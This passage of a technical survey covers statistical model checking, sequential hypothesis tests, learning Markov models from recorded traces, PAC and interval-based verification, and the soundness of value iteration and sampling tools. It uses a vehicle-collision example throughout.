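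The figure of about 9,700 runs is for the worst case, when half the runs satisfy the formula. With a collision rate of about 2%, the same number of runs gives an error of only about 0.003, so fewer runs would be enough for the original error. But stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough breaks the guarantee. Budde and colleagues describe a sound two-stage alternative, which uses part of the permitted error on a rough estimate of the probability's range, then calculates how many runs the worst probability in that range requires.

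Average rewards are harder to estimate than probabilities, because one enormous reward on a very rare run can dominate the average. If the formula has a step limit and the reward per step has a known maximum, the total reward of any run is bounded. Hoeffding's inequality, which generalises Okamoto's bound, then applies, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of the range of possible totals.

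### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes the user only needs to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold, for example whether the collision probability is at most 0.05. Younes and Simmons used the sequential probability ratio test for this, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test checks after every run whether there is enough evidence to stop, so it usually needs fewer runs when the probability is far from the threshold.

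No practical sample can distinguish a probability of 0.05 from one of 0.0500001. The user therefore chooses an indifference region, a range around the threshold in which either answer is acceptable. Suppose it is 0.04 to 0.06, and that the user accepts an error rate of 1% in each direction outside it. The test keeps a score, which starts at 0. After each run, it divides the probability of the outcome at a collision rate of 0.04 by its probability at a rate of 0.06, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to the score:

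- A clean run adds ln(0.96/0.94), or about 0.021.
- A collision adds ln(0.04/0.06), which subtracts about 0.405.

One collision therefore cancels about 19 clean runs. The answer is "yes" if the score reaches 4.595 and "no" if it falls to −4.595.

The threshold of 4.595 is the natural logarithm of 99. Any sequence of runs that ends in "yes" is at least 99 times as likely at a collision rate of 0.04 as at 0.06. So if the true rate is 0.06, the test answers "yes" with a probability of at most about 1%, the permitted error rate. The same argument works for "no" if the true rate is 0.04.

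If there are no collisions, the test ends in a "yes" after 219 runs. At the vehicle's true collision probability of 0.021, the score rises by about 0.012 per run on average, so the test takes about 380 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 3,050 for the same error rates, according to a formula that Reijsbergen and colleagues give.

The saving shrinks near the threshold. If the true probability is exactly 0.05, the score has almost no tendency to rise or fall, and the test takes about 2,400 runs on average. Younes and Simmons acknowledged that the number of runs has no definite upper limit. The guarantee also does not hold inside the indifference region. At a collision probability of 0.055, for example, the test wrongly returns "yes" about 8% of the time. Because the decision to continue depends on the results so far, the test is harder to run in parallel than one with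 a fixed number of runs, which is why Sen and colleagues used a fixed number in 2005.

Reijsbergen and colleagues argue that every test has a drawback when the probability being tested is close to the threshold. Wald's test may give a wrong answer, while a test based on a confidence interval may give no answer because the threshold falls inside the interval. Some tests avoid both problems but can need an extremely large number of runs. At the time, no model checking tool had implemented such a test.

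A simpler plan is to do a fixed number of runs and accept the system only if all of them are clean. *SMC-ES* (2026), which applies statistical model checking to control policies, uses a guarantee of this form. If the sample contains no violation, the probability of a violation is at most the stated limit, with the stated confidence. For a limit of 5% and 99% confidence, 90 clean runs are enough, because 0.95^90 is just under 0.01. But if even one run has a collision, the test is inconclusive. The vehicle is well below the 5% limit, yet it would complete 90 runs without a collision only about 15% of the time.

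The Bayesian variant treats the unknown probability as random. The user states a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before any runs, and every run updates it. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start, 89 runs without a collision make it 99% probable that the collision rate is at most 0.05. A user who is already 99% sure of this needs no runs. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore warn that the prior affects whether the answer is correct as well as how quickly the method reaches it.

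Nested formulas are a weak point for all these tests. To check `P>=0.85 [ X P<=0.01 [ F collided ] ]` by sampling, the program needs a separate test of the inner formula for each run of the outer one. If each test takes 1,000 runs, the total is a million runs. The inner tests can also be wrong, so the outer test must allow for some incorrect results. Stochastic model checking avoids this by labelling each state once with whether the inner formula holds there. Younes and Simmons thought the extra work acceptable because formulas in practice rarely have more than one level of nesting.

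### What the guarantee covers

A confidence level describes how often a method gives the right verdict over many analyses. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) uses sampling to study how a processor's inner workings can leak secrets, where deriving a probabilistic model is often infeasible. It explains that with a confidence level of 99%, users can expect at most one wrong verdict in 100 uses, though they can't tell from a particular result whether it is wrong.

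The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. If a model's probabilities are wrong, sampling it is no better than exhaustive computation, and more runs do not help. Test drives of a real vehicle avoid the modelling error, but their bound holds only for the mix of roads and weather they covered. The runs must also be independent. A thousand drives past the same parked car are much weaker evidence about parked cars in general than one drive past each of a thousand cars.

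### Systems that can only be observed

All of these methods assume that the analyst can generate new runs on demand. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) point out in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* that this is often impossible once a system is in use. A large network may contain equipment and software from many suppliers, so nobody can write a formal model of the whole. Its performance may also be meaningful only with thousands of machines, and at that scale nobody can restart it from a chosen state to test it. The analyst then has only a fixed set of recorded traces.

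With a fixed set of runs, the analyst can't choose the error rate in advance. The algorithm of Sen and colleagues instead calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of evidence at least this strong if the opposite answer were true. If 1,000 recorded drives include 21 collisions, the p-value for "the collision probability is below 0.05" is about two in a million. With 48 collisions, the evidence would be weak and the p-value high. For nested formulas, the algorithm may return "don't know", for instance when too few traces pass through an important state.

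Younes's 2005 reply, *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems*, corrected part of the algorithm and recommended the sequential test to anyone who can simulate the system, because the test lets them control the chance of a wrong answer. The reply also showed how recordings that stop too early can mislead. In its example, an event should happen within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9, but the true probability is 0.63. If 63 of 100 complete traces contain the event, the system clearly fails the requirement.

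Now suppose every recording stops before time 50. On average, 39 traces in 100 contain the event and the other 61 are undecided. An analyst who leaves out the undecided traces has 39 successes in 39 and wrongly concludes that the system meets the requirement, with a p-value of 0.016. Younes instead considers every way the undecided traces might have ended. The p-value for the same conclusion could then be anywhere from 0.00003 to almost 1, so the analyst can't tell from these recordings whether the system meets the requirement.

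## The case for learning a model from data and checking that

An analyst who has only old recordings can do more than count the collisions in them. The recordings also show how often each state followed each other state. The analyst can turn these counts into a Markov chain and check it with the methods of stochastic model checking. Suppose that in 143 recorded drives the vehicle lost track of the obstacle seven times, which makes 150 approaches in all:

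| From | To | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach | braking | 135 | 0.9 |
| approach | late | 15 | 0.1 |
| late | braking | 12 | 0.8 |
| late | collided | 3 | 0.2 |
| braking | stopped | 140 | 0.952 |
| braking | approach | 7 | 0.048 |

The probability of a collision in this learned chain is 0.021, which equals the share of recorded drives that ended in one (3 of 143), so for this question the chain gives no information beyond the count.

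A learned model is more useful for questions that the recordings do not answer directly. Suppose no recorded drive contains two late detections, so counting estimates the probability of that event as 0. The learned chain gives about 0.0004, close to the true 0.00044, because it combines late detections from some drives with losses of tracking from others. The analyst can also ask other questions, including ones with no time limit, without collecting more data.

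A learned model can also predict the effect of untried strategies. If the vehicle drove at normal speed in half of the recordings and fast in the other half, none of them shows what happens when it speeds up only after losing track. A Markov decision process learned from both halves can predict the effect of that strategy, and a model checker can find the worst case over all strategies. If the model is small, engineers can read it and may notice behaviour that nobody specified.

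But the learned chain has the same weakness as the hand-built one. If the detector tends to miss the same pedestrian twice, 0.0004 is much too low, and further computation on the chain will not reveal the error.

### Finding the states

The five states in the table were assumed. Real recordings contain only observations, and several states can produce the same observation, such as a first and a second approach with different miss rates. State-merging algorithms infer the states from the traces. An early one is ALERGIA, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994. Mao, Chen and colleagues adapted it for model checking in 2011 as AALERGIA. Their *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) covers models with choices.

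The algorithm first arranges the traces in a tree. Each node stands for the full sequence of observations so far, so "approach" and "approach, braking, approach" are separate nodes. Each node also has a count of the traces that pass through it. At this point the tree only reproduces the data. The algorithm then merges nodes that seem to lead to the same future behaviour.

*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes a common order for the merging. Confirmed states are called "red" nodes, and the candidates directly below them are called "blue". The root starts as red. If a blue node is incompatible with every red node, it becomes red itself. Otherwise the algorithm merges the best-matching pair. It stops when no blue nodes are left.

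In AALERGIA, two nodes are compatible if they end in the same observation and if, for every possible continuation, its estimated probabilities from the two nodes differ by less than

√(6ε ln n₁ / n₁) + √(6ε ln n₂ / n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the counts at the two nodes, and ε is a setting that controls how readily the algorithm merges.

Suppose the real miss rate is 0.1 on the first approach but 0.35 after the vehicle has lost track, because less time is left. In 1,000 drives, about 45 traces reach the node "approach, braking, approach", and about 16 of those continue with a miss. The observed miss rates at the two nodes differ by 0.26, which is below the limit of 0.29 for ε = 0.1, so the algorithm merges the nodes.

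The merged model still gives the right collision probability for a whole drive, about 0.024. But it also gives 0.024 for a vehicle that has just lost track, when the real risk is 0.073, about three times as high. A bad merge can therefore leave one answer correct and another wrong, which is a serious problem for a model that people want to reuse.

The learned model depends strongly on ε, which AALERGIA chooses by scoring the models that different values produce. The score is the log-probability the model gives the data, minus a penalty that grows with the number of states. The search for the best ε assumes that this score has a single peak, but in the experiments of *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* it often rose and fell several times as ε varied. The paper instead proposes a genetic algorithm that tries many ways of grouping the nodes, recombines those with the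 best scores, and allows one more state at a time until the score stops improving.

Merging also becomes slow when there are many traces. According to *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026), few researchers have worked on making it scale to data that keeps arriving.

### Asking the system questions

State merging can use only what the recordings contain, whereas in active learning the algorithm chooses what to try next. The best-known active learning method is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for systems without randomness. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) explains the two kinds of question L\* uses. Membership questions check whether the system accepts a particular sequence of inputs. Once the learner has enough answers to build a candidate model, it uses an equivalence question to check whether the model is correct. If it is not, the learner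 gets a counterexample and continues.

A random system can respond differently to the same input. In *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) first studied learning from an ideal teacher with perfect information, then replaced the teacher with tests of the real system. Their algorithm learns both the states and the probabilities. In their experiments, it was more accurate than the leading passive methods when given the same amount of test data.

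But it gives no measure of how far off its probabilities might be. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that methods of this kind give only single estimates and make strong assumptions about the model's structure. For physical systems, Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that active learning needs a reliable way to steer the system into different states, which can be expensive or impossible. They consider passive learning better in such cases, as long as the recordings are diverse.

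### Estimating every transition

If the states are visible, the learner only has to estimate the transition probabilities, and it can bound the error on each one. This approach is called model-based statistical model checking. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first practical version for Markov decision processes and properties without a time limit. The algorithm simulates runs, counts every transition, and calculates a safe lower estimate for each probability. After n visits to a state, the estimate is the transition's observed share of those visits minus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of error.

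In the paper's example, a state leads to a goal or a dead end with equal probability. In five visits, the run reaches the goal once and the dead end four times. With δ at 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 visits, the margin is below 0.05, and the range for that probability is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An earlier method would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update on this example.

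The final answer is reliable only if all the estimates are correct. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the algorithm divides the error budget among the transitions. With 12 transitions and a total budget of 0.1, each gets about 0.008. After 500 visits, this widens the margin only from 0.048 to 0.069, because the margin depends on the logarithm of δ.

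The algorithm also has to divide the error budget among rounds. It alternates between simulating and solving until the range for the answer is narrow enough, and each round is another chance to be wrong. Ashok and colleagues give the first round half of the budget, the second a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget. Most later methods use the whole budget again in every round, which invalidates their proofs, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026).

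Checking a property with no time limit requires some knowledge of the system. Suppose a coin is tossed forever and we want the probability of eventually getting heads. It is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails is enough to tell which. The algorithm therefore needs a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities in the system. If that bound is 1/3 and an action has been tried six times without leading out of a group of states, the algorithm can conclude that it never does, accepting a 10% chance of error. With a bound of 0.01 and an accepted error of 0.1%, the same conclusion requires 688 tries.

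Knowing how many successors each action has helps a great deal. Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks. With this knowledge, the range for the answer was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of them. Without it, the range was narrower than 0.1 on only six, and on five the algorithm learned nothing. The reported ranges may be somewhat too narrow, since Kueffner and colleagues found that the original program did not divide the error budget properly.

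The approach also works for other properties. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) gives the first algorithm with PAC guarantees for the long-run average reward of an unknown Markov decision process.

### Interval models and robust verification

The ranges for the individual transitions together form an interval model. In the recorded drives, the detector missed the obstacle on 15 of 150 approaches, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for this runs from about 0.06 to 0.16 at 95% confidence. If m is the miss rate at "approach" and the other probabilities are those of the original five-state chain, the probability of a collision is

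0.2m / (0.95 + 0.01m).

This rises with m, from about 0.0126 when m is 0.06 to about 0.0336 when m is 0.16. The vehicle therefore meets a 5% limit for every miss rate in this range. Whether it meets a 2% limit depends on the true miss rate, so the analyst needs more data.

Robust verification does the same for larger models, usually with a variant of value iteration. In each round, the algorithm gives every transition its lowest permitted probability. It then finds the worst case by assigning the remaining probability to the successors, starting with the one from which a collision is most likely and raising each to its limit before moving to the next. At "approach", this gives "late" a probability of 0.16 and "braking" 0.84. If the model also has choices, the algorithm can look for a robust strategy, the one with the best worst case.

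Suilen and colleagues tested how well this works when the model is learned from data. They compared single estimates with three ways of learning intervals, on problems that included aircraft collision avoidance, a slippery grid and a betting game. After each update, they computed a strategy from the learned model and compared its predicted and real performance. Predictions based on single estimates were often too optimistic, while the interval methods gave cautious predictions with a few exceptions.

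Their own method, linearly updating intervals, found the best strategy first on every problem. It starts with a wide range for each probability and treats that range as if it came from a handful of earlier observations. With the settings they used, 15 misses in 150 approaches would give a range of 0.094 to 0.156. This range is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval, but it has no PAC guarantee, and here it only just includes the true rate of 0.1.

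The method's main advantage is that it can recover when the system changes. In one experiment, Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities of two actions partway through, so the best action became the wrong one. Only their method, with a cap on the weight of old data, found the best strategy both before and after the swap. They left PAC intervals out of this test because the guarantee no longer applies once the probabilities change. A fleet of vehicles is in the same situation when it gets a retrained detector.

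Badings and colleagues have extended interval models to systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Their method divides the state space into regions and uses samples to find a range for the probability of moving from one region to another. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) later proved in *What Are the Odds?* that the method's new statistical bound is a weaker version of the older Clopper-Pearson interval, which would give narrower ranges from the same samples.

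### Does learning waste data?

The main objection to all these methods is that the learner has to estimate many numbers when the analyst wants only one. Each estimate uses data and adds error. In the recorded drives, the vehicle was in "late" only 15 times and collided in three of them, which gives a range of 0.04 to 0.48 for the probability of a collision from there. Combining this range with the one for the miss rate gives a collision probability per drive of between 0.3% and 8.1%. The confidence is only 90%, because either range could be wrong, and the calculation still treats the probabilities at "braking" as exact. The direct count of three collisions in 143 drives gives a narrower range, 0.4% to 6.0%, at 95% confidence.

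*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* tests this on standard PRISM models and some randomly generated ones, for which the true answers could be computed. The researchers gave two learning methods, AALERGIA and their own genetic algorithm, the same amount of time as PRISM's statistical model checker, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and compared the relative errors. The genetic algorithm usually beat AALERGIA, but sampling with the statistical model checker was clearly more accurate than either. Learning did well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but could be far off on larger ones.

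The learned models failed on a protocol for electing a leader among several computers. The true probability of success within a given number of rounds jumps as the number of rounds increases, but the learned models gave a smooth curve. Sampling followed the jumps. For another protocol, the event of interest was so rare that no trace contained it, and the learned models put its probability at 0. Sampling fails there too. In a third case, learning would have taken days because the state included dozens of integer variables. It took seconds after the researchers simplified the traces, but they had no general method for deciding what to leave out.

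This comparison slightly understates how well learning uses data, because the learners spent part of their time building the model and also had to guess the states. When the states are visible, a single estimate from a learned chain need not be worse. Researchers proved this in 2020 for the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state. If every transition probability is the observed share, the learned chain gives exactly the same answer as counting the failures, so a PAC guarantee needs the same number of runs. In the vehicle example, 0.021 matches 3/143 for the same reason. Every visit to a state in the recordings is followed by exactly one move, so the totals have to agree.

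The range of 0.3% to 8.1% is wide because the method bounds each transition separately and then assumes that all the errors point in the worst direction. A guarantee for every transition is not worth this extra width for a single question about runs that the analyst can count, but it may be if there are many questions or unresolved choices.

### One model for every property

According to the same 2020 work, a learned chain cannot be accurate for all LTL properties at once, however many traces the learner has. Suppose a detector runs forever with a true miss rate of 0.1, and the learned rate is 0.101. The statement "at least 10.05% of the first ten million detection attempts are misses" is almost certainly false of the real detector but almost certainly true of the learned one. An LTL formula can express this statement, though it would be enormous. If the error in the learned rate were smaller,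 a longer formula would still distinguish the two.

A uniform guarantee is possible for CTL, an older logic related to PCTL that uses "on some path" and "on every path" instead of probability thresholds. The guarantee covers the probability that a run reaches, avoids or stays within any set of states that a CTL formula can describe. It does not extend to PCTL, because a tiny error can push a learned probability across a threshold, and the probability of a larger formula that depends on that threshold can then change from 1 to 0.

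The learning algorithm needs the set of possible transitions in advance, but not their probabilities. It adds a small amount to the count of every possible transition, a technique called Laplace smoothing, so that those absent from the traces do not get a probability of zero. Otherwise, one missing transition could make a state unreachable in the learned model even though the system can reach it.

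Even when a learned model has the right transitions, small errors in their probabilities can add up if the system stays in a state for many steps. For example, a system might leave a state with probability 0.001 towards success and 0.001 towards failure at each step, so its true probability of success is 0.5. If the learned probabilities are 0.0005 for success and 0.0015 for failure, each is off by only 0.0005, but the learned probability of success is 0.25. The 2020 bound accounts for this by multiplying the error in the transition probabilities by a number of steps ℓ, then dividing by the lowest probability of settling the outcome within ℓ steps from any state where it is still open. In this example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual error is 0.25.

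In tests with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, learning a model that was accurate for all of CTL took about four to seven times as many observations as learning one for a single failure property, which is reasonable given how many properties it covers. The exception was a model of nine components that break and get repaired. It took far longer because the learner had to visit the state in which all nine are broken, which almost never occurs. For systems with millions of states, a guarantee for all of CTL was infeasible because the learner would have to visit every state many times, but it could still learn a model for one property.

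### Where learning has the advantage

The case for learning is strongest when nobody can restart the system. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* gives the example of a test water-treatment plant, from which the researchers had one long recording. They learned models of three of its roughly 50 sensors and tested them on 7,000 readings from another day. On average, the models assigned a probability of more than 0.97 to the next reading. The readings change slowly, though, so a rule that predicts no change would probably do well too.

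The same study used models learned from single recordings to estimate the long-run behaviour of simulated gene networks. For networks of ten genes, which have 1,024 states, the typical error in a state's probability was about 0.0002 after 20,000 steps. The average probability of a state is about 0.001, so the models were accurate enough to show which states are common but not to estimate the probabilities of rare ones.

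Better statistics have also made learning more sample-efficient. Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100 by replacing the usual Hoeffding bound with narrower intervals and no longer allocating the error budget to transitions that cannot affect the answer. Kueffner and colleagues went further by using confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often the analyst looks at the data. Their best method directly bounds the average value of a state's successors, the only quantity that value iteration needs, instead of estimating the individual probabilities. Their program needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best one. This is a large practical gain because each sample from an unknown system with choices may require an expensive experiment.

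Ayoughi and colleagues provide recent evidence that learned models can be readable. They studied an aerospace autopilot and a commercial program that detects attacks on computer networks. The detector was required to move in stages between "safe", "warning" and "alert", but its requirements did not mention two further states in between. State merging needs a small set of symbols, but the inputs were numbers, such as the number of network connections, so they used a decision tree to divide the numbers into the ranges that best predicted the detector's state. In a simplified example, the ranges for the number of connections were below 454, 454 to 3,499, and 3,500 or more.

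With these ranges, the learned models had 49% fewer states and transitions on average and were 42% more accurate than with ranges chosen by experts. The engineers could check the requirements on them and see how the detector behaved in the two unmentioned states. But the models were deterministic, so they gave no probabilities, and Ayoughi and colleagues tested them only against further executions of the system. Even if such a model satisfies a requirement, the real system may violate it in a situation the recordings never covered.

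## Whether the stated error bounds hold

Widely used tools of both kinds, exhaustive and sampling, have made errors that were larger or more frequent than they stated. An exhaustive tool is supposed to keep every answer within a tolerance set by the user, such as 0.000001. A sampling tool only has to keep its answers within the tolerance chosen for it in a given share of analyses, such as 95%. The exhaustive guarantee is stronger, which is a common reason for preferring exhaustive tools.

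### When value iteration stops too early

For years, most tools stopped value iteration when a round changed no value by more than the tolerance. But values can change that little in a round while still far from the solution.

Suppose a system reaches its goal with probability one in a million at each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.000001. If the tolerance is 0.00001, the tool stops there because the change is smaller than the tolerance, but the error is about 50,000 times the tolerance.

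Some tools can compare the change with the current value instead. With that relative criterion, the computation in this example would stop after about 91,000 rounds, with an answer of 0.083.

A tool can get this system right by solving the equation for the loop directly, which is an option in PRISM. That does not help when the slow progress involves many states. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example in which a run starts in the middle of a line of 21 states. The first step is equally likely to go left or right. Each later step is equally likely to go one state further out or back to the middle. By symmetry, the run ends at the left end with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM reported convergence under both stopping criteria, returning 0.00098 after 10 rounds under the absolute criterion and 0.198 after 780 rounds under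 the relative one.

*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar model with 41 states on three model checkers. All three failed, and one of them, MRMC, returned 0. The paper then checked whether the problem occurs in ordinary models, using 294 combinations of model and property from PRISM's own benchmarks and a tolerance of one millionth. The error exceeded the tolerance in 67 of them. Only two of these errors were larger than 0.001, and the worst answer was 3266.9987 instead of 3267.

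So the flaw rarely caused large errors on the standard benchmarks. But the same researchers also found a simplified model of an error handler, not designed to cause trouble, for which value iteration gave a probability of 0.33 when the correct answer was 0.69. Because value iteration approaches the solution from below, stopping early always makes a failure look less likely than it is.

### Bounds from below and above

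Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs a second sequence with the same updates, starting from 1 in every state where failure is not already certain. The first sequence can only rise towards the true value and the second can only fall towards it, so the true value always lies between them. The tool stops when the gap is smaller than the tolerance.

In the one-in-a-million example, the first round gives a range from 0.000001 to 0.999999, so the computation has obviously hardly started. The width of the range after n rounds is 0.999998ⁿ, so it takes about 5.8 million rounds to get below 0.00001. On the line of 21 states, Haddad and Monmege needed 10,548 rounds to get a range from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

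They also proved a limit on the number of rounds. Let η be the smallest nonzero probability in the model, and suppose that from every undecided state, under any strategy, the run has some way of reaching a final outcome within I steps. The chance of doing so is at least η^I in every block of I steps, so after n blocks the gap is at most

(1 − η^I)ⁿ.

For the one-in-a-million example, I is 1 and the formula gives a limit of 11.5 million rounds, about twice the actual number. For models with long paths and small probabilities, the limit can be extremely high.

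The upper sequence can also stay above the true value. Suppose a state in a Markov decision process has two actions, one that waits in the same state and one that leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and to failure otherwise. The best chance of reaching the goal is 0.5. Each update takes the larger of the state's current value and 0.5, so a value that starts at 1 stays at 1. End components cause this problem because some strategy can stay in them forever. Haddad and Monmege therefore merge each end component into one state before iterating and remove the actions that cannot leave it.

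For expected rewards, the upper sequence has no obvious starting value, so Baier and colleagues calculate one from how often a run can return to each state. Their starting values were often several orders of magnitude too high, but this usually added relatively few rounds. In one case, however, the number of rounds rose from 5 to 159. They also solved the model one group of connected states at a time, starting from the end, which often reduced the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more.

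Later methods try to get a safe upper bound with less computation. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) tracks the probability that the run has reached the goal and the probability that it is still undecided. In the one-in-a-million example, these are 0.000001 and 0.999998 after one round. Every undecided run is back at the start, so the answer v satisfies v = 0.000001 + 0.999998v, which gives v = 0.5. With more states, the method solves one such equation per state and uses the highest and lowest solutions to bound what the undecided runs can still contribute.

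### Rounding errors and certificates

All of these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so a sum meant as a lower bound can exceed the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) uses the ability of ordinary processors to round in a chosen direction, always rounding the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up.

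The repairs have had faults too. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains a mistake that causes a problem on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. In another model checker, mcsta, interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. Kohlen and colleagues therefore used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify interval iteration from the theory down to the low-level code. The verified program was about as fast as the leading tools.

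Verifying a whole model checker in this way would be a huge task. It is easier to make the tool output evidence for its result, called a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error that make this worthwhile: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in third-party software the tool relies on.

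To certify an upper bound, the tool gives a number for each state, and the checker applies a single update. If no number rises, they are all valid upper bounds. The reason is that further updates can't raise them either, so the sequence settles on a solution of the equations, and the true probabilities are the smallest solution. Here is a certificate that the vehicle collides with probability at most 0.0211:

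| State | Claimed upper bound | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| approach | 0.0211 | 0.021044 |
| late | 0.2009 | 0.200848 |
| braking | 0.00106 | 0.001055 |

The claims for "stopped" and "collided" are 0 and 1, and the update leaves them unchanged. Optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound, tests its guess in the same way.

For a lower bound, the numbers must not fall, but this test would accept a false claim that "stopped" leads to a collision with probability 1, because "stopped" only leads back to itself. The certificate therefore also gives a number of steps to the target for every state with a positive claim: 0 for "collided", 1 for "late", 2 for "approach" and 3 for "braking". The checker confirms that each of these states except the target can move to one with fewer steps. "Stopped" cannot, so its lower bound has to be 0.

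Chatterjee and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that their certificates are sound, and produced a verified checker. They also added certificates to Storm's interval iteration and used them to certify reference results in the standard benchmark collection, which other researchers use to test their tools. A certificate covers only the finished list of states and transitions, so it would not reveal a mistake in how the tool built that list from the user's description.

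### Why sampled intervals miss the truth too often

The corresponding test for a sampling tool is its coverage, the share of repeated analyses in which the interval contains the true value. Many common intervals reach the stated confidence level only on average over all possible probabilities, so for some systems the coverage is lower than stated.

Most of these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The textbook interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the observed rate, with the standard error estimated from the same runs. But the theorem is about the limit as the number of runs grows, and for rare events the approximation can be poor even with a fairly large sample.

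If an analyst simulates the vehicle 50 times and the true collision probability is 0.021, there is a 35% chance that no run contains a collision. The observed rate and the estimated spread are then both 0, so the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true probability. Its coverage is therefore only about 65%.

Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough also makes the stated error bound less reliable, even with Clopper-Pearson intervals. A sample that has too few collisions by chance tends to give a narrower interval, so the tool is more likely to stop when its estimate is too low.

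Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 tools for estimating probabilities:

| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Tool decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | sound (Okamoto) | not available |
| Cosmos | sound (Clopper-Pearson) | unsound |
| FIG | unsound | unsound |
| HYPEG | not available | unsound |
| modes, before the survey | sound (Okamoto) | unproven |
| MultiVeStA | not available | unsound |
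| Plasma Lab | sound (Okamoto) | sound (Okamoto) |
| PRISM | unsound | unsound |
| SBIP | unsound | sound (Okamoto) |
| SMC Storm | not available | unproven |
| Uppaal SMC | sound (Clopper-Pearson) | unsound |

With a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools had a sound default, though three of those used Okamoto's bound, which is looser than necessary. When the tool chose the stopping point during sampling, only two of ten had a sound default. The two "unproven" entries are for an adaptive method by Chen that met its guarantee in tests but lacks a complete proof. The survey covers only defaults, and some tools offer better options, such as PRISM's method based on the work of Hérault and colleagues.

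The 2024 preprint by Budde and colleagues recommended the Wilson interval with continuity correction as sound, and modes used it by default for a while. The version published in 2025 lists the interval as unsound because, at high confidence levels, its coverage falls slightly below the stated confidence when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Since version 3.1.281, modes has used Clopper-Pearson instead. When the user sets the permitted error, modes calculates the necessary number of runs in advance, which preserves the guarantee.

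The entries for the other tools describe the versions available in late 2024 or earlier. PRISM has since gone from version 4.8.1 to 4.11, so its users should check which interval their version computes before relying on its confidence level.

### Average rewards

Textbook intervals for averages also fail when a large reward is rare. In an example from Budde and colleagues, a run earns a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise nothing, so the true average is 1. The reward has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 runs. When it never appears, the estimated average and spread are both 0, so the textbook interval contains only 0. In their experiment, the nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

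If rewards have no upper limit, no statistical method can use samples alone to give a finite upper bound on the average reward and be right 95% of the time for every possible system. If a method gives a finite bound after 1,000 runs of some system, the system can be changed so that, with probability one in a million, a run earns a reward large enough to push the average above that bound. In 99.9% of analyses of the changed system, none of the 1,000 runs includes the new event, so the data look the same as before and the method gives the same bound, which is now too low.

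In these models, the total reward of a run often has no upper limit. Any loop with a reward on it is enough to cause this. For example, if a run earns a reward of 1 each time the vehicle enters "late", the average total is finite, but a single run can enter "late" any number of times.

A bound is possible in theory if the analyst knows limits on the number of states, the smallest probability and the largest reward per state. Very long runs are very unlikely in a finite Markov chain, so the analyst can use these limits to calculate how much the longest runs could add to the average. The calculation is too pessimistic to use. For a chain of five states with a smallest probability of 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, Budde and colleagues found that the calculation has to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps, even with a permitted error as large as 1.

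With a step limit, Hoeffding's inequality applies, but Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality when the number of runs is fixed. For every threshold, it compares the share of sampled runs with a reward up to that threshold and the true probability of such a reward. With confidence 1 − δ, after k runs, the two differ by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2k))

for all thresholds at once. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

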